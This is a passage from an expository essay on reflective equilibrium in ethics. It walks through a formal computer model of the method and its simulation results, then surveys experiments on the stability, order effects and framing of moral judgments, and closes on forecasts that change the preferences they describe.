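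It can be hard to tell a slip from a change of outlook. Perhaps Nora always thought that people have a right to know about their own lives, but hadn't applied this to the doctor. Giving up the judgment would then make the description of her more accurate, much as learning about his dehydration corrects Lonnie's preference for milk. Or perhaps she had no settled view about rights to know, and adopted one because it made her principle tidier. We could test this by reminding her of her sister's lie without mentioning any principle. If that changes her mind about the doctor, the change probably comes from something she already believed.

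On the deliberative interpretation, Nora may be trying to find a moral truth that doesn't depend on her opinions. If so, revising a false judgment is progress, even if the result describes her old views poorly. The slaveholder who becomes an abolitionist gives up much of his old outlook, and a moral realist will think he now sees the matter more accurately.

But revision is progress only if the reasons for it tend to lead towards the truth. Tersman thinks that reflective equilibrium serves the aim of uncovering moral truth. Beisbart and Brun connect it instead with *understanding* a subject through a theory, and accept that this can require trade-offs. A principle that people can apply may be preferable to one that is slightly more accurate. Understanding is a reasonable aim for a theory, but pursuing it means that Nora can't assume every improvement to her equilibrium brings her closer to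 the truth.

Rawls wrote in the 1970s that the search for equilibrium is "a kind of psychology" and doesn't presuppose objective moral truths. Constructivists go further and hold that moral facts depend on what people would accept after suitable reasoning. If equilibrium constitutes the moral facts, there is no prior truth that a revision could get wrong, but it matters a great deal what makes the end point authoritative. Beisbart and Brun leave this open. The end point may be authoritative because it has good features, such as coherence and respect for the input, and the process is only a way of getting there, or because a proper process led to it.

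Nora can pursue both aims if she writes down and dates her first answers before she looks for a principle. The list records what she thought about the doctor before any theory influenced her, and she can still decide that she was wrong. Comparing it with her later answers would show how much of the agreement came from finding a principle that fitted her judgments, and how much from changing her judgments to fit the principle.

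## A computer model of reflective equilibrium

In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) built a computer model that records a simulated person's first judgments. The person revises her judgments and principles in turn, and the computer always compares her latest judgments with her first ones. Critics had complained that reflective equilibrium was too vague to assess, and the model's first purpose was to show that the method could be stated exactly and without contradiction.

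### Commitments, theories and the score

In the model, a topic is a fixed list of sentences and their negations, together with the logical connections between them. A person's *commitments* are the sentences she accepts. She may accept a sentence, accept its negation or take no view. She can't accept both, but her commitments may still conflict in less obvious ways. Her *theory* is a consistent set of sentences from the same list that serve as principles.

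The main example has seven sentences, s1 to s7. Beisbart and colleagues give them no content, so the wording below is invented, but the logical connections are theirs.

| Sentence | If s1 is true | If s2 is true |
|---|---|---|
| s1: Lying is always wrong. | – | false |
| s2: An act is right if it does more good than harm, and wrong if it does more harm than good. | false | – |
| s3: It is wrong to tell a lie that makes no difference to anyone. | true | open |
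| s4: Nora's sister was wrong to say that their father was well. | true | false |
| s5: The salesman was wrong to lie about the brakes. | true | true |
| s6: It is right to lie to the violent man. | false | true |
| s7: It is right to break a lunch date to take a stranger to hospital. | open | true |

The computer gives each combination of commitments and theory a score:

*Z = αA · account + αS · systematicity + αF · faithfulness.*

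The three weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. With seven sentences, the three parts work as follows:

- *Account* measures how well the theory fits the current commitments. It equals 1 − (a/7)². The penalty a rises by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each implication of the theory that the person hasn't accepted.
- *Systematicity* is higher for theories that imply a lot from a few principles. It equals 1 − ((p − 1)/q)², where p is the number of principles and q is the number of sentences that follow from them, counting the principles themselves.
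- *Faithfulness* equals 1 − (f/7)², where f is the number of starting commitments that the person has dropped or reversed. New commitments cost nothing.

However often the person revises her views, f counts changes from her starting commitments, not her most recent ones. So her commitments update while one part of the procedure stays tied to P₀. Armstrong's seven selves had no such tie, since each judged only the next. In this model, small changes add up, and because their total is squared, the second lost commitment adds three times as much penalty as the first, and the third adds five times as much.

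### One run, step by step

In the example that Beisbart and colleagues call case C, the person starts with s3, s4, s5, s6 and s7. These five judgments are consistent, but neither s1 nor s2 fits them all. The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness. The computer first finds the best theory for the current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats. The formulas give these scores:

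| Step | Change | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The theory becomes s2 and s3 | 0.948 | 0.980 | 1 | 0.9705 |
| 2 | Nora reverses s4 and accepts the rest of the theory | 1 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.9867 |
| 3 | The theory becomes s2 alone | 0.980 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.9908 |
| 4 | Nora drops s3 | 1 | 1 | 0.918 | 0.9918 |

At step 1, s2 by itself would explain three of Nora's judgments, but it contradicts her judgment about her sister and doesn't cover pointless lies. Adding s3 as a second principle makes the theory less systematic, but the gain in fit outweighs that loss, so the pair scores 0.9705, compared with 0.9517 for s2 alone.

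At step 2, Nora has to decide whether to keep her judgment that her sister was wrong. Keeping it lowers Z by 0.0071, because it doesn't fit the theory. Giving it up lowers Z by only 0.0020, because faithfulness has a small weight and this is the first starting judgment she has given up, so she decides that her sister did nothing wrong.

The computer then re-evaluates the theory. As a principle, s3 explains only itself, so removing it gains 0.0112 in systematicity and loses 0.0071 in account. Removing it at step 1 would have lost 0.0300 in account, because the theory already fitted badly and squaring increased the effect of each further misfit.

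Nora now believes that pointless lies are wrong, but no principle supports the belief. Dropping it improves account by 0.0071 and reduces faithfulness by 0.0061, so at step 4 she stops having a view on pointless lies. Two more steps change nothing, and the process ends. Nora lost the judgment because it didn't fit a simple theory, not because she discovered any reason to think such lies are acceptable.

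The margin at step 4 is only about 0.001. If the weight on faithfulness were 0.12 and the weight on systematicity 0.53, Nora would still reverse s4 but would keep s3. Even with those weights, she would drop s3 if the computer measured faithfulness from her previous commitments, because dropping it would then count as a first loss again, not a second. So the fixed starting point can change the result, but only if faithfulness to it has enough weight.

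The result of the run also depends on chance. At step 1, a theory made up of s1 and s7 gets the same score as one made up of s2 and s3, and the computer chooses between them at random. On the other path, Nora ends up believing that lying is always wrong. She keeps her judgment about her sister, decides that it is wrong to lie to the violent man, and drops her view about the lunch date. Both end states score 0.9918, although they contradict each other about the principles, the sister and the violent man.

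In the earlier example, Nora was much surer of her judgment about the violent man than of any principle. The model leaves out how strongly a person holds each commitment, though Beisbart and colleagues say this would be easy to add. Giving her judgment extra weight would break the tie in favour of s2.

The other cases in the paper are less evenly balanced. In case B, the person accepts s2, s3, s4 and s5, which is inconsistent because s2 implies that s4 is false. She ends up dropping s2 and adopting s1, which explains her other three commitments.

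### Why the process stops, and where

The process always stops. The computer changes a theory or a set of commitments only if the change raises Z, so it can't return to a combination of theory and commitments it has left, because Z would have to fall. The number of combinations is also finite. If a person can accept, deny or leave open each of seven sentences, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 possible sets of commitments. Eventually no revision raises Z, and the person has reached a fixed point.

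The fixed point needn't be the best state available, because the computer never changes the theory and the commitments at the same time. Suppose that someone's present theory and commitments score 0.95 together, and that a different theory with different commitments would score 0.98. If the new theory scores only 0.90 with the old commitments, and the old theory scores only 0.90 with the new commitments, then either change alone would lower the score, so the process stops at 0.95.

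Beisbart and colleagues call a state a *global optimum* if no other state has a higher Z for the same starting commitments. A *full* equilibrium is a global optimum in which the commitments are exactly what the theory implies. To find out how often the process reaches such states, they ran two sets of 500 simulations with the same seven sentences, one with random starting commitments and the weights above, and the other with the starting commitments of their four cases and random weights.

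| What varied | End points that were global optima | Share of these that were full equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Starting commitments | 95% | 75% |
| Weights | 88% | 65% |

About 71 per cent of all runs in the first set and 57 per cent in the second ended in a full equilibrium. A state can have the highest possible Z without being a full equilibrium, for example when keeping an old judgment that the theory doesn't support lowers Z less than giving it up would.

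Freivogel (2023), in *Virtuously Circular*, repeated both experiments with a new program and got almost the same percentages. But when Freivogel swapped the weights on account and faithfulness, giving faithfulness 0.35 and account 0.1, 98 per cent of end points were global optima and only 5 per cent of those were full equilibria. With these weights, a person tends to adopt a simple theory and keep her old judgments whether or not they fit it.

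In case C, for example, Nora could accept that lying is always wrong while still believing it is right to lie to the violent man. With the swapped weights, this contradictory state is a global optimum and scores 0.9918, the same as the two coherent end states with the original weights. A high Z therefore doesn't show that someone's views are coherent, and scores calculated with different weights aren't comparable. This is a good reason to require consistency, or a full match between commitments and theory, as well as a high score.

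Freivogel found the same pattern across ten randomly generated sets of logical connections, with 100 starting points each and 276 combinations of weights. When account had more weight than faithfulness, an average of 74 per cent of the globally optimal end points were full equilibria. Otherwise the average was 13 per cent.

### The tipping line, and removing the anchor

In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) compare the original model with three variants across 576,000 combinations of settings. Two variants leave out the squaring, so every lost commitment adds the same penalty. The results for these two variants change sharply at a *tipping line*, where account and faithfulness have equal weight.

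Suppose that a theory conflicts with several of Nora's starting judgments. Without squaring, giving up any one of them gains her αA and loses her αF, however many she has already given up. If αA is larger, she should give up all of them, so her best state always matches her theory completely. If αF is larger, she should keep all of them, including any that the theory contradicts. In the original model the change is more gradual, because Nora may gain overall by giving up one judgment but lose overall by giving up the next.

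Squaring matters because, without it, the choice between respecting old judgments and fitting the theory becomes all or nothing. Beisbart and colleagues didn't argue for squaring, though Freivogel suggests a plausible reason for it, that small departures from the ideal should matter less than large ones.

Freivogel and Cacean also tested versions in which a person can change only one sentence at a time. This is more realistic, since the original model has her compare every possible set of commitments whenever she revises them. One reconstruction of Thomson's article on the trolley problem uses 25 sentences, which would give her about 850 billion sets to compare. But the simpler search reaches a global optimum less often, and its success rate falls as the list of sentences gets longer. None of the four versions was best on every test.

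The starting commitments matter even when faithfulness has very little weight. In case C, if αF is tiny but above zero, the best states are still the two described earlier. Many single-principle theories fit their own implications perfectly, so faithfulness decides between them, favouring those that keep most of Nora's judgments.

If αF is zero, nothing breaks the tie. Freivogel proves that every global optimum then consists of a single principle and its implications, and that all of these states are full equilibria with a perfect score of 1. The seven sentences above give 14 such states, one for each sentence and one for each negation. Nora could take "the salesman was not wrong to lie about the brakes" as her only principle, accept what follows from it, and get a perfect score. This is the Tuesday theory again, and the requirement that αF weights is the one that excludes it.

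Part of the problem is how the model measures systematicity. Any theory with just one principle gets the highest score, even if it implies nothing but itself, which Freivogel points out as a flaw. A better measure would exclude some of the 14 states, but it wouldn't be enough to connect the remaining ones to what Nora used to think.

Even at zero, the starting commitments slightly influence the process, because the computer chooses the first theory to fit them. After that, nothing pulls Nora back towards them.

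### Conservatism and convergence

Freivogel's *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?* tests the complaint that reflective equilibrium is too conservative by comparing the model with two deliberately minimal procedures. One finds the smallest set of axioms for the starting commitments and accepts whatever follows from those axioms. The other drops a commitment at random if the commitments are inconsistent, and otherwise changes nothing.

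The results of 11,250 simulations depended on the weights. With one set, people in the model moved less from their starting views than they would have under the first lazy procedure, and kept more inconsistencies than under the second. With another set, they did better on both counts and ended up with simpler theories. The model was generally less conservative when account and systematicity had most of the weight.

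The charge of conservatism is therefore too general, since people can use the method conservatively or radically. But moving further from one's starting views is an improvement only if those views were bad. The simulations used randomly generated commitments with no content, so they contained no prejudices to remove or insights to lose.

Freivogel also studied whether people with different starting views would come to agree. One experiment used 13,000 random sets of logical connections, each with two random starting points. About half of the 26,000 starting points led to at least one full equilibrium, and 77 per cent of those led to only one. Of the pairs in which each person had a single full equilibrium, only 27 per cent reached the same one.

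The process did bring people closer together. Two people's views were compatible if someone could accept both sets without contradiction. Among pairs who both reached full equilibrium, the share with compatible views rose from 7 per cent at the start to 31 per cent at the end. Some of this increase has little to do with agreement, because many of the random starting views were self-contradictory, and so incompatible with anyone's, while a full equilibrium has to be consistent.

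In a second experiment, the computer tried every possible starting point for 30 sets of connections. For one of these, 1,143 starting points led to only 22 different sets of final commitments. This reduction counts against the charge that the method can justify any outlook. But for all 30, every sentence on the list appeared in one full equilibrium and its negation appeared in another, so people with different starting points could still reach opposite answers about whether a particular sentence was true.

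Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, are more pessimistic about groups. In their model, ten people consider cases one at a time, and each case is a list of features that are present or absent. Each person has a rule, which consists of a central case and a limit on how much other cases may differ from it. Someone might accept any case that shares at least three of four features with a typical example of knowledge. People also have intuitions about whether they should accept or reject some of the cases.

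When an intuition conflicts with the rule, the person can change the central case, change the limit, suppress the intuition or return to the case later. Everyone is certain to reach an equilibrium eventually. But when the ten people started with different rules, they usually reached almost ten different equilibria. They often diverged even when they started with the same rule. The more intuitions they had, the further apart they ended up, because each conflict gave them another chance to choose differently.

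The group came close to a single equilibrium only when its members had the same starting rule, habits for resolving conflicts, view of which features matter most and number of intuitions, and considered the cases in the same order. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think real people are very unlikely to share all this. They suggest that people who do reach agreement probably influence one another, which the model does not allow.

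Their assumption that people can never reconsider a case after accepting or rejecting it may make agreement harder than it would be in life. It guarantees that each person finishes, but it also preserves the effects of early choices. In Beisbart and colleagues' model, people can reverse any commitment at any step, so an early difference is more likely to disappear. The two models therefore don't give conflicting answers to the same question. Both suggest that people who reason carefully and separately shouldn't expect to end up with the same views.

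### A score with nothing to match

Beisbart and colleagues describe a rise in Z as progress. It is progress in coherence, at least when the weights favour coherence, but whether it also improves accuracy depends on something the model doesn't contain.

Suppose s2 is true, so good and harm determine whether an act is right. Nora then starts case C with three true judgments, a false one about her sister, and one about pointless lies whose truth s2 doesn't determine. By step 4 she has found the true principle and corrected the false judgment.

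Suppose instead that all five of Nora's starting judgments are true, which is possible because they are consistent. Then s1 and s2 are both false. By step 4 she has adopted a false principle, wrongly changed her mind about her sister and given up a true belief about pointless lies. The steps and the scores are the same in both stories.

The result is no better if the aim is to describe Nora's original outlook. Her five starting judgments are the best evidence of that outlook, and she holds only three of them at the end. Faithfulness measures this loss, but its weight of 0.1 is too low to prevent it. A higher weight would keep more of her old judgments, including any that were slips, because the model has no means of distinguishing slips from convictions.

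The weights raise a similar difficulty. Beisbart and colleagues suggest that supporters of the method could look for weights that produce the results they expect from it. Freivogel selects weights partly by how often they lead to full equilibria. Both are sensible ways to develop a model, but neither could show that one set of weights leads more often than another to true beliefs or to a person's real values.

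A researcher could add a target by writing a hidden list of correct answers, giving people starting judgments that were right 70 per cent of the time, and counting how many were right at the end. The result would depend heavily on how tidy the list was. The preference for systematic theories would help people find the correct answers if a single principle generated them all, but would lead people to give up true judgments if the answers were untidy. The researcher would have to decide how tidy to make the list, and could not learn from any simulation how tidy morality is, or how tidy Nora's values are.

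## Experiments on whether moral judgments change when they are examined

In the computer models, a simulated person's commitments stay the same until the procedure revises them, but real people's judgments are less settled. Nora might say on Monday that a doctor may lie to a dying patient and on Thursday that he may not, without having thought about it in between. If so, the judgments she uses to test her principles depend partly on when and how she made them.

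A changed answer can have several causes. It may be *noise*, random variation like the small day-to-day differences in a bathroom scale's readings. It may be *distortion*, in which an irrelevant feature of the question pushes answers in a particular direction. Or it may be *learning*, if something Nora considered earlier gave her a good reason to change her mind. She can average out noise and should try to remove distortion, but she has no reason to undo learning.

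### Asking the same question again

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave people six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. In one, poisonous gas is leaking into a room with five workers, and a visitor can divert it into a room with one. Participants rated each action from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), and again six to eight days later. The analysis covered 288 people, nearly all from the UK.

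On average, 49 per cent of ratings changed between the two rounds, and 14 per cent moved from one side of the midpoint to the other. These reversals were large, averaging 3.6 points. The reversal rate ranged from 8 per cent for the dilemma about a surgeon who could kill a patient for his organs to 20 per cent for the one about the gas. Just over half the participants reversed at least one judgment, but only about one in twenty reversed three or more. Each person saw the dilemmas in the same order both times, so a change of order can't explain the results.

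Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested whether people had changed their answers because they had thought about the dilemmas during the week and found reasons to do so. They invited everyone back for a third round and analysed the answers of 241 people. Those who had changed an answer between the first two rounds were more likely to change it again, whereas someone persuaded by a good reason would usually stay persuaded. Only 16 per cent of participants said that thought or discussion had changed their mind about any dilemma, and they accounted for 19 per cent of the reversals between the first two rounds. This is fairly good evidence against learning as the explanation, though not conclusive, since people often don't know why they changed their minds.

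Noise would explain much of the pattern. Suppose, to simplify, that each person has a usual view of each dilemma and expresses it with probability p every time someone asks. Two answers conflict with probability 2p(1 − p). If that equals 0.14, p is about 0.92, so a single answer would differ from the person's usual view about one time in thirteen. The majority of three answers would differ from it only about one time in sixty. Nora's dated list of first answers would therefore be a better record of her outlook if she answered each question on three different days before looking for a principle.

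As with the witnesses to the traffic light, repetition helps only if the errors are independent, but the same misleading wording could influence Nora on all three days.

### Changing the order of the cases

The best-known evidence of distortion comes from the trolley problem. In the *switch* case, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the *push* case, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man into the boxcar's path. Most people think pushing the man is worse than diverting the boxcar.

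*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order in which people consider such cases affects their judgments, about as much for professional philosophers as for other people. For their follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated actions from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Flipping the switch averaged 3.2 when people considered it first, and 4.2 when they had just considered pushing the man or dropping him through a trapdoor. The average for pushing changed less, from 5.5 when people considered it first to 5.2 when they considered it second.

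The order also affected whether people saw a moral difference between the cases. When switching came first, 24 per cent gave both actions the same rating, compared with 45 per cent when pushing came first.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half the participants to think about arguments on both sides and about other versions of each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. This group took about twice as long and were less likely to rate the two cases the same, but the order of the cases influenced their ratings just as much. The order effect was no smaller among philosophers who specialised in ethics, claimed expertise on the trolley problem, or said they had held a stable opinion about it before the experiment.

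The order might also affect which principles people accept. According to the *doctrine of double effect*, it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than to cause the same harm as a side effect. This would explain why pushing the man is worse than flipping the switch. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62 per cent of the philosophers in the original experiment accepted the doctrine if they had seen the switch case first, but only 46 per cent if they had seen the push case first. When the order of another pair of cases, about moral luck, shifted judgments in the same direction, the gap was larger, with 70 per cent accepting the doctrine under one arrangement and 28 per cent under the other. Among respondents with doctorates who worked on ethics, the figures were 62 and 29 per cent.

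Schwitzgebel concludes that philosophers' skill in cases like these lies more in finding principles to justify judgments they have already made than in applying principles consistently. If so, a philosopher could bring her judgments and principles into agreement even if both resulted from the order in which she read the examples.

However, the follow-up did not reproduce this result. Philosophers accepted the doctrine at nearly the same rate whether the switch case came first (59 per cent) or the push or trapdoor case did (62 per cent). The two experiments differed in several ways, and only 66 philosophers in the second took part under conditions close to the original, too few to show whether the first result was a fluke. The follow-up did find another sign that cases can influence principles. Of the philosophers who had read about pushing the man, 22 per cent said that harming someone face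 to face is morally *better* than harming them impersonally, compared with 32 per cent of those who had read about the trapdoor. So there is strong evidence that order changes judgments about cases, but mixed evidence that it changes principles.

### Changing the words

Changes in wording are easier to interpret than changes in order, because participants haven't seen an earlier case they could learn from. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, used Bernard Williams's story about a traveller in South America. A captain is about to have twenty prisoners shot but offers to release the others if the traveller kills one. In some participants' version the traveller was "you", and in others' he was called Jim.

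Among 62 professional philosophers, 36 per cent of those who read the "you" version said the traveller was morally obliged to shoot, compared with 9 per cent of those who read about Jim. Among 40 undergraduates the pattern was reversed, with 19 per cent for "you" and 53 per cent for Jim. The groups were small, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but it is hard to see how both patterns could be reasonable responses to a change from "Jim" to "you". Tobia and colleagues consider whether philosophers might think their own motives are better than Jim's. They reply that anyone defending the philosophers this way would have to show both that philosophers believe this and that it is usually true.

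The follow-up experiment by Schwitzgebel and Cushman included a larger test of wording. Participants imagined a disaster threatening hundreds of people and chose between a programme that would certainly save some of them and one that might save everybody or nobody. Among philosophers, 79 per cent chose the risky programme when the options described how many people would die, but only 32 per cent did when they described how many would be saved. The wording had just as much effect on philosophers who knew about this kind of experiment, who should have recognised that the numbers were meant to be exact. This counts against the defence that people might understand "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the safe programme more attractive.

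Perhaps only people's final verdicts are so easy to influence. A person could be unsure whether to divert the boxcar but quite sure that killing someone counts against it. Andow (2019), in *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?*, tested this by asking roughly 400 people in the UK whether a death counted against an action and whether saving five people counted in its favour. Two experiments found no evidence that their answers depended on whether the agent was "you" or someone called Abigail.

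This is encouraging for theories that start from such considerations, but the judgments were less secure than one might expect. About a quarter of participants did not agree that causing an innocent person's death counted against the action. In the second experiment, about a fifth gave different answers about the same consideration in two trolley cases. Some may have misunderstood the question and given their overall verdict instead.

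### Order effects that may be reasonable

Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, argue that the principle that a judgment is unreliable if order affects it is ambiguous. On one reading, experiments show the kind of influence the principle describes, but the principle is false. On the other, the experimental evidence is weak, and the principle would also imply that deliberation, testimony, memory and perception are unreliable, since order affects all of them in the same sense.

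An order effect could be harmless if it is large partway through a set of cases but disappears by the end. Suppose Nora thinks it equally likely that killing one person to save five is wrong and that it isn't, so her odds that it is wrong are 1 to 1. One case gives her a reason that triples those odds, and another gives her a reason that halves them. If she considers the cases in that order, her odds rise to 3 to 1 and then fall to 1.5 to 1. In the opposite order, they fall to 0.5 to 1 and then rise to 1.5 to 1.

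People who rate the switch case first haven't yet thought about pushing anyone, and thinking about that might give them a good reason to judge flipping the switch more harshly. For example, they might notice that both actions kill someone who was in no danger. *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress* lists this sort of reasoning from consistency as one way people can improve their moral views. If such reasoning explains the order effect, people who started with the switch should rate it more harshly when asked again at the end. In the follow-up experiment, they had no chance to revise their first rating.

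The question about double effect is a better test, because it came after everyone had seen both cases. If people were learning as Nora does in the calculation, the order of the cases should not have affected their answers. The gap between 62 and 46 per cent in the original experiment therefore suggests distortion. The follow-up found no gap, which is consistent with learning, but also with people having decided about the doctrine years ago and ignored the cases.

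In general, the three explanations lead us to expect different results:

| Test | Noise | Distortion | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again in the same way | Answers vary in both directions | The same bias tends to recur | The new answer usually lasts |
| Show two groups the same cases in opposite orders, then ask about all of them again | No consistent difference | The groups may still differ | The groups should agree |
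| Change an irrelevant word | No consistent difference | A consistent difference | No consistent difference |

The explanations can also all be true at once. Someone might learn from the push case, overreact to it because it is vivid, and then tick the wrong box.

It would help to tell people what had influenced their answers and see whether they still stood by them. When a reader of Schwitzgebel's blog suggested this, he replied that the information might reduce the order effect, or might strengthen it by making people more anxious to seem consistent. He added that even if their answers became stable, they might not track the moral truth.

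### One counterexample against a principle

Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, tested whether a case can change what people think of the principle that in life-or-death situations one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". Most people agree with this principle when they see it on its own, but most also think that a surgeon must not kill a patient and use his organs to save five others.

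In the first experiment, 195 people recruited online judged six short stories and then rated several statements, including the principle. For half of them, the last story was the one about the surgeon. Among the 67 who came back about six hours later, those who had read about the surgeon agreed with the principle less than the control group did, by about 0.8 standard deviations right after the stories and 0.6 when they returned.

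The second experiment, with 117 people in the final sample, included groups who rated the principle only after the delay. Those who had read about the surgeon still agreed with it less than the control group did. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person from the control group would give the higher rating about 67 per cent of the time. Horne and colleagues argue that a passing emotion would have faded by then, and that a wish to look consistent is an unlikely explanation because they used unrelated stories and statements to hide the study's purpose.

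Learning is a plausible explanation, because the surgeon's case is a counterexample to the principle. But about two thirds of the people who started each experiment didn't return, although their first ratings were similar to those of the people who did. A vivid story could also distort someone's views for longer than six hours. A useful comparison would be a case that makes the principle look attractive, such as one where a trivial lie saves a hundred lives. People who read both cases should end up with similar opinions of the principle, whichever case they read first.

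It is also unclear how much anyone's moral outlook changed. Participants may have agreed with a principle containing "always" without taking the word literally. Lerner et al. (2013) point to research in which people accept false generalisations such as "All ducks lay eggs", although male ducks lay none. If participants understood the principle this loosely, they may have opposed such killings all along, and the surgeon's case may have shown them what the words implied. Their second answer would then be a more accurate report of the same outlook.

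### Defending an answer one never gave

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a magic trick to test whether a judgment that people can explain well is really theirs. They asked 160 people walking through a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale. Some rated general principles, and others rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as government surveillance of email.

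The experimenters then asked the participants to read some of their answers aloud and explain them. A slip of paper had come off the page and stuck to the back of the clipboard, which reversed the meaning of two statements. Someone who had strongly agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email now seemed to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted to.

Participants corrected slightly less than half of the reversed answers, usually saying they must have misread the question. 69 per cent accepted at least one reversal, and 53 per cent argued clearly for the opposite of an opinion they had just given. Independent raters, who didn't know the original answers, judged which side the arguments supported. People with more extreme opinions noticed reversals more often, but 31 per cent of reversals went undetected even when the original rating was at the end of the scale.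 People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing reversals than anyone else.

Hall and colleagues resist the conclusion that these people had no real attitudes, which would mean that much of the Swedish public had no opinion on the main moral issues of the day. They suggest the experiment may reveal flexibility, which is sometimes a virtue, since a person can see merit on both sides of a complicated question.

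Another possibility is that people reasonably trusted the page. If Nora finds a note in her own handwriting saying that she opposes surveillance, she has some reason to think she had grounds for writing it, and she may look for them. But the note is false evidence, so her new opinion would still be a product of the trick. The experimenters explained the trick at the end of the session, so the study doesn't show whether the reversed opinions would have lasted.

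The result is a problem for the requirement that someone in reflective equilibrium be able to explain why she gave up a judgment. Many of these people could fluently explain a view they had never held, so the fluency of Nora's explanation is weak evidence that it is true. Her reasons may still be good, since an argument against surveillance can be sound even if she thought of it only because of a trick.

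### Whether choosing changes what people prefer

Related experiments study choices between things such as household goods or pictures. In the classic design, people rate several objects, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. They tend to rate the chosen object higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists have often concluded that choosing changed people's preferences.

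Keith Chen and Jane Risen argued that this design would produce the same result even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose Nora's true liking for two prints is 6 and 4 on a ten-point scale, but each rating she gives is randomly one point too high or too low. She happens to rate both prints 5, so the experimenter sees a tie and asks her to choose. She takes the print she really likes more. When she rates them again, her ratings will average 6 and 4, so the gap grows from 0 to an average of 2 even though her liking for each print hasn't changed.

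The illusion arises because the experimenter picked a pair with tied first ratings. Some of those ties are accidental, and Nora's choice shows which print she liked more all along. To correct for this, experimenters can have some participants rate the objects twice before choosing. If the ratings still move apart in favour of the object they later choose, the choice can't have been the cause. Only a larger change among participants who choose after the first rating and before the second is evidence that choosing affects preferences.

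Choice blindness experiments offer another test, because the experimenter decides which option people believe they chose. Lund University's *The Choice Blindness Lab* reports that people given false feedback about a past choice later change their preferences to match it. Chen and Risen's explanation would predict a change in the opposite direction, because the feedback contradicts the real choice. These studies still have to account for people who notice the trick. Those who don't notice may have had weaker preferences to begin with, so the size of their change may not apply to everyone.

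### From short scenarios to long reflection

Most of these experiments took minutes, and the participants had little reason to care about the answers. Even the philosophers whom Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked to reflect typically spent less than two minutes on each case. Nora's reflection on lying could take months and involve her friends, her own experience and many cases besides the four she started with. The experiments show that brief effort and professional training don't reliably remove distortion, but not whether its effects grow, fade or cancel out as someone keeps thinking.

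The closest evidence comes from a university course. *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (Oktar, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) compared 137 students taking a semester of introductory moral philosophy at Princeton with 62 students who weren't. At the beginning and end of the semester, the students gave their views on issues such as eating meat, abortion and reparations for slavery.

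The philosophy students' views changed by an average of 0.26 points more on a seven-point scale, and they were more likely to switch sides. Views on eating meat changed a good deal, while those on abortion barely changed. Students who came to rely less on intuition tended to change their views more. Those who came to rely more on deliberation became more confident, but didn't change their views any more than other students.

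The students chose their own courses, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure, although their initial views and thinking styles were similar. Classmates could also have influenced one another. Oktar and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the results, because on the two topics that changed most, an initial consensus broke up over a semester of shared arguments.

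The study shows that sustained reflection can change people's moral views about real issues, but it does not show whether the changes were improvements or whether a different syllabus would have produced different views. To test the effect of the syllabus, a university could randomly assign students to two versions of the course that presented the same arguments in opposite orders, then ask them all the same questions a year after it ended. If the two groups still disagreed, the order of the arguments would have shaped their considered views as well as their first reactions.

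## When a standard changes the preferences it is meant to follow

Any standard based on people's preferences can become out of date if people hear about it and change their preferences in response. For example, a newspaper might report that 40 per cent of a town favours a new policy. If some readers then change their minds because of the report, the figure will no longer be correct. A philosophy syllabus may also change students' opinions, but this doesn't make the syllabus out of date, because nobody works it out from those opinions.

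### Forecasts that allow for their own effects

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani were more hopeful in a 1954 paper on prices, as was Herbert Simon in a paper on elections the same year. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) set out the argument that the two papers share.

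Publishing a prediction can change the outcome. Let s be the published forecast and R(s) the outcome once people have heard it, both between 0 and 1. The forecast comes true if R(s) = s. When s is 0, the outcome can't be lower than the forecast, and when s is 1, it can't be higher. If R is continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, there must be at least one forecast that comes true.

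In an invented town, 40 per cent of people favour a policy if nobody publishes a forecast. If the newspaper publishes a forecast of s, support becomes 0.3 + 0.5s, because some people like to agree with their neighbours. Publishing the true figure, 0.4, raises support to 0.5. The newspaper polls again and publishes 0.5, which raises support to 0.55. Publishing the next two polls raises it to 0.575 and then 0.5875, and with further polls it approaches 0.6. A forecaster who knew the formula could have published 0.6 at the start and been right.

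The forecast now matches opinion in the town exactly, but only 40 per cent of people favoured the policy before the newspaper published it. Support stays at 40 per cent only if the newspaper publishes a false figure of 20 per cent, so no published figure could have been accurate and also left opinion unchanged.

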